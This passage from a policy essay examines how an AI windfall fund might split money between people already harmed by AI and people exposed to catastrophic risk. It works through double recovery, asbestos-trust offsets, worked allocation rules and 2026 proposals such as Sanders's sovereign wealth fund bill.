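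These experiments are good at showing how a few headlines immediately affect people's opinions. They can't show the effects of years of news coverage, or how legislators and charities divide their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the results similarly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding and regulation. Hoes and Gilardi also focus on whether fear of catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms, and the reverse might still happen.

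The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, said he had been wrong about both public opinion and policy. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

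*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reports that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. It argues that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action. A campaign for a windfall fund might therefore win more public support by talking about people AI has already harmed, even if it also aims to protect people exposed to catastrophic risk.

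Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate about AI risks shouldn't be "either-or". That is reasonable advice about attention, because someone can worry about fraud and extinction in the same week. But it doesn't help divide a fund, because the same dollar can't go to both the translator and the driver.

### When the harmed should come first

People already harmed have the stronger claim to cash if they have lost something substantial, can't recover it elsewhere, and would benefit much more from the money than the exposed people who would otherwise receive it. The fund also has to hold money back for people AI will harm later, or it will favour this year's victims for no good reason. Under these conditions, a translator with no severance pay should come before a driver who wants $49 for his exposure.

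A person already harmed by AI loses her priority over someone exposed to catastrophic risk if the same money could make a catastrophe much less likely, because the exposed person would then be asking for a better chance of staying alive. She also loses it if her employer or an insurer will cover her loss, or if the exposed person is so poor that a small payment would help him more than a larger one would help her. For example, an applicant whose lost chance of a job was worth $250 has suffered a real harm, but that alone is a weak reason to pay her before a poor farmer who needs medicine.

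Giving priority to people already harmed is also harder to defend if a company promised, before exposing others to risk, to pay them for it. The company would then owe them that money, even if someone else needed it more.

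## How can the same loss be paid for twice?

A fund that pays people for being at risk, and then pays those who come to harm, may pay for the same loss twice. Suppose a thousand people each face a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000, and ten of them do lose it. The fund could pay all thousand people $1,000 each for the risk, or it could wait and pay the ten $100,000 each. Either way it spends $1 million, but if it does both, it spends $2 million on a total loss of $1 million.

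Each of the ten then has $101,000 for a loss of $100,000. This is *double recovery*, in which one person collects twice for the same loss. The fund has also made a *double charge*, because it has paid once for the risk and again for the harm, which together come to more than the total loss. Deducting the $1,000 from each harmed person's award ends the double recovery but saves only $10,000, because the 990 people who escaped harm keep their payments.

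| Rule | Each harmed person gets | Each unharmed person gets | The fund spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the risk only | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Pay for the harm only | $100,000 | Nothing | $1 million |
| Pay for both | $101,000 | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Pay for both and deduct | $100,000 | $1,000 | $1.99 million |

If N people each face a probability p of a loss L, their total expected loss is NpL. Paying everyone for the risk, then paying those who are harmed for their loss minus what they already received, has an expected cost of NpL × (2 − p). That is 1.5 times the expected loss when the risk is 50 percent, and 1.99 times when it is 1 percent. The deduction therefore saves the smallest share when a small risk is spread over many people, as it may be with AI.

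The fund could avoid paying for the same loss twice by giving everyone $500 and the ten harmed people a further $50,000 each, but each of those ten would then receive $49,500 less than their loss. Endörfer's combination of 50 cents for everyone under the flight paths and $500,000 for each person hit pays for the same injuries twice, because it costs $10 million and the injuries amount to $5 million.

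### Two payments for two losses

The 990 might reply that exposure is a harm or a wrong in its own right, so the fund owes them for it separately, just as a trespasser who breaks a window may owe something for the trespass as well as for the glass. But the fund calculated the $1,000 as 1 percent of a $100,000 loss. If the payment is for disrespect or for violating a right, it is hard to see why it should equal a fraction of a loss that most of them never had. McCarthy does price a right against risk in this way, but treats direct payment and a guarantee as alternatives.

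Paying for both is also fair when the harm and the feared catastrophe are different events. If the fund pays the translator $30,000 for her lost salary and $1,000 for her exposure to human extinction, it has not paid for anything twice, even if the same company caused both. Extinction can't be paid for twice, since no second payment could follow it. The risk of paying twice arises with catastrophes that people could survive, and with harms that may be part of a catastrophe.

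Barbara Fried, a legal scholar at Stanford University, argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012) that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct seen at different times, though many philosophers treat them as two kinds of conduct. When a motorist speeds through a town, we call his driving risky before we know the result, and harmful afterwards if he hits someone.

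She is sceptical of attempts to find some other wrong in the risk. If a man points a loaded gun at your head and pulls the trigger, she thinks the main wrong is that he could have killed you. His contempt and your fright matter much less. On this view, a payment for the risk of death and a payment for the death would have the same justification.

Fried asks which risky activities a state should allow and sets aside who should bear the costs. Her argument doesn't settle who should bear them, because one act can cause two losses. The speeding motorist may break a cyclist's leg and her bicycle, and he owes her for each. But anyone who wants both payments has to point to a second loss. Fried accepts that there sometimes is one, such as lasting fear or the cost of medical tests. She also holds that without some harm there is nothing to compensate, so the bus driver would have no claim for exposure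 alone.

### A lost job as a step towards catastrophe

Some accounts of AI catastrophe begin with the harms that the translator and the pensioner have already suffered. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine with an *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, companies have resisted the taxes needed for a basic income, and fake videos and surveillance have destroyed public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

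Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without such a shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human work. About 60 percent of US output goes to workers, who spend much of it on things people want. If AI does the work instead, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want, and people have less power to make them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise includes the replacement of human labour in its pathway to a gradual loss of control, which ends with people unable to afford basic necessities.

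A fund could easily pay for the same wages twice. Suppose it puts the chance of gradual disempowerment at 4 percent and values everything a bus driver would lose at $1 million, including $200,000 in future wages. It pays him $40,000 for his exposure, of which $8,000 is for the wages. In 2036 self-driving buses replace him, and the fund pays him $200,000 for the same wages. It could deduct the $8,000 from this second payment, but it would still have paid drivers who kept their jobs for wages they never lost. Leaving wages out of the exposure payment avoids both problems. The other $32,000 is for the risk to his life and freedom, so he can fairly keep it.

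It would be a mistake to treat any payment for a lost job as part payment for the catastrophe. A fire that destroys one house may also endanger the rest of the street, and an insurer who compensates the owner for the loss has done nothing about the neighbours' risk. Mass unemployment could similarly harm the people who lose their jobs and raise everyone's risk of catastrophe.

Replacing the translator's salary may not even make up for her own share of a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable on government payments while losing their influence over the economy. For example, a translator who lives on money from a fund can't go on strike. They also warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, so a tax-funded windfall could replace her income while weakening her influence as a voter.

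How much of this belongs in an exposure claim depends on how likely job losses are to lead to catastrophe. The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts make catastrophe look too likely, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised resistance. If he is right, the driver's claim for exposure to gradual disempowerment shrinks.

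### Fear and safety spending

Economists often value a risk of death by looking at wages. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional one in 10,000 chance of death, they are valuing the risk at $10 million per life. That $1,000 has to make up for whatever they dislike about the danger, including worrying about it. A fund that used this figure to pay for exposure and then paid separately for ordinary worry would pay for the worry twice.

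The overlap is probably small for someone like the driver's neighbour, who spent $3,000 on therapy for panic attacks about AI. Few builders need therapy because they might fall off a scaffold, so their wages are unlikely to cover anything so severe. If a tenth of a $1,000 exposure payment were for worry, the fund should deduct $100 from her $3,000, not the whole $1,000. But wages aren't broken down into pay for worry and pay for the danger itself. If a fund chose a deliberately low value of $100,000 for a life without looking at wages, it would have no particular reason to think the figure included worry.

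The fund can also pay for the same loss twice when it spends money on safety. Suppose each person faces a 2 percent chance of death over the next ten years. If a life is valued at $100,000, compensation for that risk is $2,000. The fund spends $50 a person on safety research, which cuts the risk to 1 percent. If it still pays everyone $2,000, it has paid for one of the two percentage points twice, once to remove it and once to compensate people for it. The fund should deduct $1,000 from each payment, the value of the risk removed, rather than the $50 that the research cost. If the research doesn't reduce the risk, the fund should still pay the full $2,000.

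That deduction applies only to future danger and doesn't reduce any debt for earlier years. The fund would also struggle to measure the improvement, because expert forecasts differ by much more than one percentage point.

### How the law deals with overlapping payments

The basic legal rule is that nobody may collect more than their full loss, however many people caused it. If two careless motorists injure a cyclist and a court puts her loss at $90,000, she can collect from either or both, but no more than $90,000 in total. This rule prevents double recovery but not a double charge, because a court applies it to one claimant at a time and never adds up what everyone else received.

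A second rule concerns people who fall ill twice from the same exposure. Traditionally, someone could sue only once over a wrong and had to claim for all future losses in that lawsuit. Suppose asbestosis has cost a worker $50,000, and he has a 10 percent chance of a cancer that would cost him $1 million. Under the traditional rule, he would have to claim for the cancer now, and many courts would give him nothing for a chance that small. Under the *two-disease rule*, he can collect $50,000 now and sue again if the cancer appears. In 1982 Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals court judge, applied this reasoning to the case of Henry Wilson, who had died of mesothelioma. His widow could sue over the cancer even though the time limit for suing over his earlier, mild asbestosis had passed.

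Courts that let people return in this way generally don't award them money beforehand for the risk of the second disease, so that disease isn't paid for twice. A windfall fund could do the same for harms that people survive. After paying a translator for her lost job, it could let her claim again if a criminal later used a cloned voice to steal her savings, so it wouldn't need to pay her in advance for that risk.

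*Proportional liability*, which Glen Robinson defended in 1985, takes the opposite approach. A company that exposes a worker to a 10 percent chance of a $1 million cancer owes him $100,000 for the risk, whether or not he falls ill. On average, this costs the company the same as waiting to compensate the workers who fall ill, but only if the payment replaces any later claim. If the worker can also sue for $1 million when the cancer appears, the company pays about twice as much on average.

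The fund can use the same arithmetic when the harm has already happened but nobody can tell who suffered it. In the earlier example, 419 graduates failed to get a junior post, 19 of them because of AI. If a lost post is worth $20,000, AI cost the group $380,000, and the fund could pay each of the 419 about $907. It would spend no more than the total loss. However, 400 people would be compensated for posts they would have missed even without AI, and the other 19 would get far less than they lost.

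The law also uses *offsets*, which reduce one payment because of another. In Shelley, Cohn and Arnold (2008), *The Need For Transparency Between the Tort System and Section 524(g)*, three lawyers for insurers work through an example under Texas law. A jury puts a plaintiff's loss at $1 million but finds him 10 percent at fault, which leaves $900,000. He has already received $400,000 in settlements, so he can collect $500,000 more. A defendant who was 10 percent at fault may have to pay up to $100,000 of that.

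Offsets are harder to set when the other payer is nearly bankrupt. Suppose a jury awards a mesothelioma victim $1 million and assigns Manville 30 percent of the blame, but the Manville trust pays only $17,500. A court using the Pennsylvania method that Shelley and colleagues describe would deduct the $17,500. A New York court would deduct the settlement or the settling company's share of the award, whichever is larger, so it would deduct $300,000. The Pennsylvania method is better for a windfall fund that aims to avoid paying twice. If another fund accepts a pensioner's $40,000 claim but pays her only $4,000, she is still $36,000 short.

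### Did asbestos victims collect twice?

Asbestos victims can claim from the trusts of bankrupt companies and also sue companies that are still solvent. There is a bitter dispute over whether this has led to double recovery, and most of the people writing about it work for one side or the other.

The nonprofit research organisation RAND compared six states in *Links Between Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts, Tort Cases Examined* (2011) and reported that some plaintiffs could in effect recover once in court and again from the trusts. This could happen when nobody produced evidence in court that the bankrupt companies' products had also exposed the plaintiff to asbestos. RAND warned that paying twice would leave less in the trusts for future victims. Asbestos defendants, insurers and the US Chamber of Commerce helped to fund the study.

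The strongest evidence from someone who represented neither side comes from George Hodges, the judge in the bankruptcy of Garlock, which made asbestos gaskets. Hodges (2014), in *Order Estimating Aggregate Liability*, found that after the big insulation makers went bankrupt, evidence that their products had harmed the plaintiffs often disappeared from lawsuits against Garlock. Some law firms had used their control of this evidence to get larger settlements. Hodges therefore rejected an estimate of $1 billion or more based on Garlock's past settlements and set its debts at $125 million.

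Mark Behrens, a lawyer whose firm mainly defends companies, collected further examples for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Disconnects and Double-Dipping* (Behrens, 2016). In one, taken from the Garlock ruling, a Texas man denied knowing the name Babcock & Wilcox one day after his lawyers had filed a claim with that company's trust. He won $1.35 million from Garlock. Behrens also cites a study of 1,844 lawsuits against another defendant, Crane. In the cases where Garlock was also a defendant, plaintiffs eventually made an average of 18 trust claims, and about 80 percent of these claims or the exposures behind them were not disclosed in the lawsuit against Crane.

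Elihu Inselbuch, who represents asbestos victims, says in *Mr. Inselbuch's Responses to Written Questions* (2016) that double recovery is legally impossible. He compares a victim to someone in a six-car crash who may sue all five of the other drivers. If a jury determines the loss, the court deducts what the victim has already received. A defendant who then pays the verdict takes over the victim's right to claim from the asbestos trusts. But Inselbuch also says that fewer than 1 percent of cases reach a verdict that somebody pays. In the rest, victims collect a series of settlements, and nobody determines the full loss. If so, nobody can know that the settlements never exceed it.

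His side has also criticised RAND. *A Critique Of RAND's Three Reports On Asbestos Trusts And Asbestos Litigation* (Inselbuch and Sackett, 2015) argued that RAND's own data refuted its suggestion that plaintiffs deliberately failed to name bankrupt companies. RAND published a reply.

There is good evidence that some lawyers hid information, but much weaker evidence that victims collected more than they had lost, because a defendant can pay more than its share while the victim still gets too little. Behrens quotes an estimate that a typical mesothelioma victim received about $560,000 from lawsuits and $600,000 from 22 trusts. If a jury would have put the loss at $2 million, that victim is $840,000 short, even if Garlock paid several times its share.

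False claims are a separate problem. Harry Kananian died of mesothelioma in 2000, and his estate sued a tobacco company over asbestos in cigarette filters. Shelley and colleagues report that his lawyers had told one trust he handled insulation at a San Francisco shipyard, when in fact he had only walked through it as a soldier on his way to a troopship. Trusts paid the estate as much as $700,000 based on inconsistent accounts like this one.

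Secrecy makes double payment harder to detect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the payment rules of 52 asbestos trusts. Its report, *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), found that 33 had provisions to keep claimants' information confidential. Victims' lawyers say this protects private medical and financial details, and that defendants can subpoena what they need. A windfall fund could avoid much of this dispute by valuing each person's loss at the start and requiring applicants to let banks, employers and other funds tell it what they have paid.

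### A test for any two payments

Before making a second payment, a fund could ask four questions:

1. Can it describe and price each payment without mentioning the other? If the first is simply a chance of the second, they cover the same loss.
2. If they cover the same loss, is the same person getting both? Then it should deduct the first payment from the second.
3. Will people who escape the loss keep money they received for the risk of it? Then the fund will pay out more than the total loss, and it should make only one kind of payment.
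4. Has a bank, employer, court or other fund already paid for the loss? Then it should deduct the money that actually arrived.

Suppose ten bookkeepers each have a 10 percent chance of losing $20,000 in wages to AI. The fund pays each of them $2,000 for that risk and $1,000 for the risk of human extinction. One of them then loses her job and the $20,000, but gets $5,000 in severance pay. The fund has already paid her $2,000 for the risk of this loss, so it subtracts that and the severance pay from the $20,000 and sends her $13,000. It doesn't subtract the $1,000, because that was for the risk of extinction.

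The worker who lost her job was not paid twice for her loss, but her nine colleagues each received $2,000 for wages they never lost. The fund spent $33,000 on lost wages, although the actual loss after her severance pay was only $15,000. It would have done better to put all ten workers on a registry, hold back the $2,000 payments, and pay her the $15,000 when she lost her job.

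## What would each rule pay out of one fund?

Suppose a windfall fund holds $500 billion, slightly more than the company in the Windfall Clause example would owe for a year. In this example, all of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive face the same catastrophic risk from AI. Ten million of them have also proved that AI already in use cost them $40,000 each, a total of $400 billion. The translator is one of the ten million, and the bus driver isn't. The harm figures are invented, because nobody has a reliable worldwide total.

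### Equal shares

If the fund pays everyone the same amount, each person gets about $60. For the translator, that is 0.15 percent of what she lost. The ten million harmed people together get about $600 million, or just over 0.1 percent of the fund.

People can support this rule if they think everyone has an equal claim to the wealth AI creates, or if they agree with Bostrom and colleagues that anyone who shares the danger should share the benefits. But $60 is very little compensation for the danger, since it would cover a 1 percent chance of death only for someone who valued her life at $6,000.

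The rule does most for the poorest people. For someone living on $3 a day, $60 is nearly three weeks' income.

The fund wouldn't have to check anybody's losses, but it would have to find 8.3 billion people and pay each of them exactly once. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. If each payment cost $2 to make, the fund would spend $16.6 billion on delivery, or about 3 percent of its money.

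### Paying the harmed first

If the fund pays all proven losses first, the translator gets her full $40,000, and $100 billion is left. The fund could share that out at about $12 per person or spend it on reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Ex post contractualists would favour this rule because each harmed person's loss is much larger than the benefit most other people would get from $60. Someone who didn't yet know whether AI would harm her might also choose it out of self-interest. In this example, one person in 830 has a proven loss. Compared with equal shares, paying the harmed first works like insurance sold at its expected cost, because she gives up $48 for a one in 830 chance of $40,000.

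A drawback is that the fund pays more to people with higher incomes, because they have more to lose. If a translator in London loses $40,000 and one in Nairobi loses $4,000 from losing the same amount of work, the fund pays the Londoner ten times as much.

Checking claims could also be expensive. The Manville trust's expected cost was $164 a claim with standard values and $2,321 without them. At those rates, checking ten million valid claims would cost $1.6 billion or $23 billion. The fund would also have to pay to check claims that fail. If five people applied for every valid claim, checking all 50 million applications at the higher rate would cost $116 billion, more than the fund has left after paying the losses.

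The $100 billion surplus also depends on the number of valid claims. At 12.5 million claims, the fund would have nothing left for anyone else, and with more claims it couldn't pay every loss in full.

### Pro rata payment and the price of a risk

To pay claims pro rata, as many asbestos trusts do, the fund needs to put a monetary value on the driver's exposure as well as the translator's loss.

If workers want an extra $1,000 to accept a one in 10,000 chance of death, economists put the *value of a statistical life* at $10 million. They use this figure to price small risks, and it doesn't mean that a person would agree to die for $10 million.

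*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of $10 million per life because US government agencies use figures of about that size when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year's US output per person, about $85,000, but a person who dies could lose perhaps 40 more years of life.

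The claims of the 8.3 billion people exposed total $830 trillion, about three times the OECD's forecast for world output in 2060. The fund can pay 0.06 percent of each claim. The translator gets about $24 for her $40,000 loss, plus the $60 that everyone gets for exposure. The result is almost the same as equal shares.

At a lower forecast of a 0.01 percent risk of death, close to what the expert panel's lowest forecast implies, each exposure claim would be worth $1,000. The translator would then get about $2,300 for her loss, nearly a hundred times as much as before, while the driver's payment would fall only from $60 to $57. The two groups' total claims would be equal only if the risk were about five in a million. At that level, the translator would get about $25,000 for her loss and the driver would get $30.

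This rule suits people who agree with McCarthy that putting someone at risk creates a debt. It treats the fund like a bankrupt company, with the driver and the translator as two of its creditors. Someone who accepts the debt might still question its size. People may demand proportionately more to accept a 1 percent chance of death than a one in 10,000 chance, which would make the driver's claim larger. But AI may also cure diseases that would otherwise have killed him, and Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates. A fund that subtracted such benefits might owe the driver much less, or nothing.

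Pro rata payment is also the hardest of these rules to run. The fund's administrators would have to identify every living person, check ten million losses, and agree on a forecast and a value of life. At a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, they could spend $2,321 checking a claim that pays $24.

### Lower values of life in poorer countries

The $10 million figure is for Americans, and people in poorer countries can't afford to pay as much for safety. Jones puts the value of an average American's remaining life at about 180 times annual consumption, which was about $56,000 per person in 2023. If the same multiple applied to a farmer who consumes $2,000 a year, his life would be valued at $360,000 and a 1 percent risk of death at $3,600. The multiple may be lower for very poor people, who have little to spare after buying food.

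Suppose average consumption worldwide is $8,000 a year and the multiple stays the same. At a 1 percent risk, the exposure claims fall from $830 trillion to about $120 trillion, and the translator gets about $167 instead of $24, still less than half a percent of her loss. The risk at which the two groups' claims are equal rises from five in a million to about 33 in a million.

The lower values are also unfair. Under this version of the rule, an American would get about $417 for exposure and the farmer about $15, although the same catastrophe would kill them both. A government has some reason to use its own citizens' willingness to pay when deciding how much of their money to spend on safer roads. That reason is much weaker when the farmer is seeking compensation from foreign companies that have put him in danger. Using one value for everyone would avoid the problem by giving every exposed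 person the same payment.

### A mixed rule

A fund could instead make capped payments for proven losses, then spend money on reducing the risk, then pay everyone a dividend. If the cap is $30,000 a person, the ten million harmed people get $300 billion, safety work gets $100 billion, and the remaining $100 billion pays everyone $12.

In this example, the cap pays everyone three quarters of their loss. Real losses vary, so the cap would cover a larger share of small losses than of large ones. A pensioner who lost $10,000 to a voice-cloning scam would get all of it back, while an investor who lost $2 million would get $30,000.

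A cap on each payment wouldn't protect the safety budget if more people claimed than expected. With 20 million claims of $30,000, the fund would owe $600 billion before it reached the second step. To avoid this, the fund could also cap the group's total at $300 billion, which would give 20 million people $15,000 each. Some asbestos trusts used similar limits to protect money for cancer patients.

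Jones offers a way to estimate whether the safety work would be worth more than another $12 each in cash. In the baseline version of his model, the risk is 1 percent, and half of it would remain however much people spent. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^f,

where f is the amount spent as a share of one year's GDP. US GDP is about $29 trillion, so $100 billion makes f about 0.0034 and lowers the risk by about 12 in a million. If a life is worth $10 million, that reduction is worth about $120 to each person, ten times the cash. But to the farmer whose life the formula values at $360,000, it is worth about $4, so he would be better off with the $12. Cash and safety work come out equal at a value of about $1 million a life.

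The least certain input in this calculation is how much risk a given sum would remove. Nobody has measured it, so Jones tries a wide range of values. In most cases, his model supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing, and the average across his simulations is over 8 percent. The main exceptions combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. He also points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

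No single moral theory leads to the mixed rule. Someone who cares most about the largest individual losses could support the first step, someone worried about catastrophe the second, and an egalitarian the third. A person with a strong corrective claim would object to the cap, because if a company wrongfully cost her $40,000, she would still be owed $10,000 after the fund paid her.

The mixed rule is expensive to run because the fund has to check losses, judge safety projects and pay everyone alive. The dividend is the least efficient part, because delivering each payment would cost $2, a sixth of its value. The fund could wait until the dividend was larger, or it could pay $100 each to the poorest billion people, though it would then have to identify them.

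The table compares the rules before administration costs, with a life valued at $10 million everywhere.

| Rule | Person with a proven $40,000 loss | Person who is only exposed | Spending on reducing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $60 | $60 | None |
| Harmed first, the rest as cash | $40,012 | $12 | None |
| Harmed first, the rest on safety | $40,000 | Nothing | $100 billion |
| Pro rata, 1% risk | $84 | $60 | None |
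| Pro rata, 0.01% risk | $2,356 | $57 | None |
| Pro rata, about five in a million risk | $25,030 | $30 | None |
| Mixed | $30,012 | $12 | $100 billion |

### The Sanders bill

Politicians and AI companies proposed several funds in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) proposes the largest. It would require any company with more than $200 million in annual AI receipts to issue new shares to the US government until the government held half of the company. Each year, Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value, less running costs.

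Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the shares would be worth $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for everyone in the United States. Congress would decide how much to spend on direct payments and how much on things like health care, education and housing, so the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a cheque.

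If Congress chose direct payments, each American would get an equal share. The translator and the driver would each get $1,000 if they lived in the United States and nothing if they lived elsewhere. Dividing the same $350 billion among everyone in the world would give each person about $42. Leaving out the girl in Azerbaijan would be hard to justify if the reason for paying were exposure to catastrophe.

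But according to the bill's findings, the public should share the wealth because companies built AI from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, which makes it a public resource. The findings also accuse a few "oligarchs" of essentially stealing this work, which sounds like a corrective claim. They mention developing AI safely but don't give catastrophic risk as a reason to pay anyone.

Sanders deals with catastrophe in a separate bill, which he and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. This bill would protect the driver because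 he is in danger, while the other would give him a share of the wealth because he is an American.

The two bills could conflict, because a ban on superintelligence would probably lower AI companies' share prices, and the dividend depends on those prices. If the shares lost half their value, the $1,000 dividend would fall to $500. Sanders's office points out that the government wouldn't bear the companies' losses. That is true in the sense that it would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would still receive less.

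It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, the fund must be able to pay the dividend without selling its shares, so most of the money would have to come from the companies' own dividends. For the public's half to produce $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders about $700 billion a year.

### Proposals from AI companies and a British MP

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. OpenAI calls these ideas early and exploratory. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it suggests paying the returns directly to citizens "regardless of their starting wealth or access to capital". Such payments would also be close to equal shares within one country. The Decoder notes that OpenAI left open how to finance the fund.

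According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Urges New Economic Rules for the AI Era*, OpenAI lists AI systems escaping human control among the technology's risks but presents the fund as a way to share economic growth. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the company was in early talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts displaced workers first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes wage insurance, which would pay people who have to take a lower-paying job the difference in wages, much as trade adjustment assistance did for some older workers. He also suggests tax incentives for employers to keep staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would add long-term income support, perhaps as a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains.

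Amodei takes catastrophic risk seriously, but he would address it with regulation. Outside testers would check powerful models for four dangers, including loss of human control, and the government could block a model that failed. The driver would get no payment for being exposed to the risk, though he would benefit if the tests worked.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. He argues that the public should own a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help companies create value. For example, a data centre is worth much more if the state helps it connect to the electricity grid years earlier. This argument is based on what the public has contributed, so it covers people whether or not AI has harmed them. Byrne also hopes that sharing the wealth will make workers more willing to use AI,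 which is a practical reason to pay them and doesn't imply that they are owed anything.

Other proposals aim to get money to harmed workers without requiring each one to prove that she lost her job to AI. In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (2026), the technology investor Cannon suggests giving adults investment accounts. Opening a $1,000 account for every American adult would cost about $270 billion, or $190 billion if the scheme excluded households with $500,000 or more in wealth. Alternatively, workers could qualify when unemployment in their sector reached 1.5 times its ten-year average, which would be 6 percent in a sector that averaged 4 percent.

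That trigger would be much cheaper to administer than checking individual losses. But it would also pay some workers whose jobs were safe, and it might miss graduates who had never worked in any sector. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* similarly describes an "AI Dividend" as insurance, with payments tied to signs such as falling wages or employment. A plan from Senator Mark Kelly's office proposes an AI Horizon Fund that would spend the industry's money on training.

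Public ownership could even increase the driver's danger. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A government that relied on AI shares to pay voters $1,000 a year would have a reason not to stop a dangerous project. Sanders's bill is meant to prevent this. It would give the fund's managers votes and board seats and require them to promote public safety, even against a company's financial interests. But they would also have to promote financial solvency, and the public might object to a smaller dividend.

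### Public support and the bill's progress

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whether the US government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. This wording is a paraphrase from Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). Tilo's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (2026) reports that 69 percent were in favour, and 64 percent when the policy was linked to Sanders.

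This is strong support for creating a fund, but people who want one may disagree about who should get the money. A respondent could have been thinking of a cheque for every American, help for people who lose their jobs, or less power for AI companies. In the same survey, 81 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of risky AI systems. More people supported this power, which could protect the driver, than supported a fund that might pay him, although Verasight didn't ask them to choose.

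British opinion suggests a similar demand for sharing AI's economic benefits. In a May 2026 poll by the Policy Institute at King's College London, cited by Byrne, 65 percent of the public thought these benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7 percent thought society would share them fairly. Sixty-nine percent were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses.

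Some Republicans also like the idea of public ownership. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, Vice President Vance said President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, but prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash.

Sanders's bill has made little progress. He introduced it as S. 4825 on 18 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no later action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.
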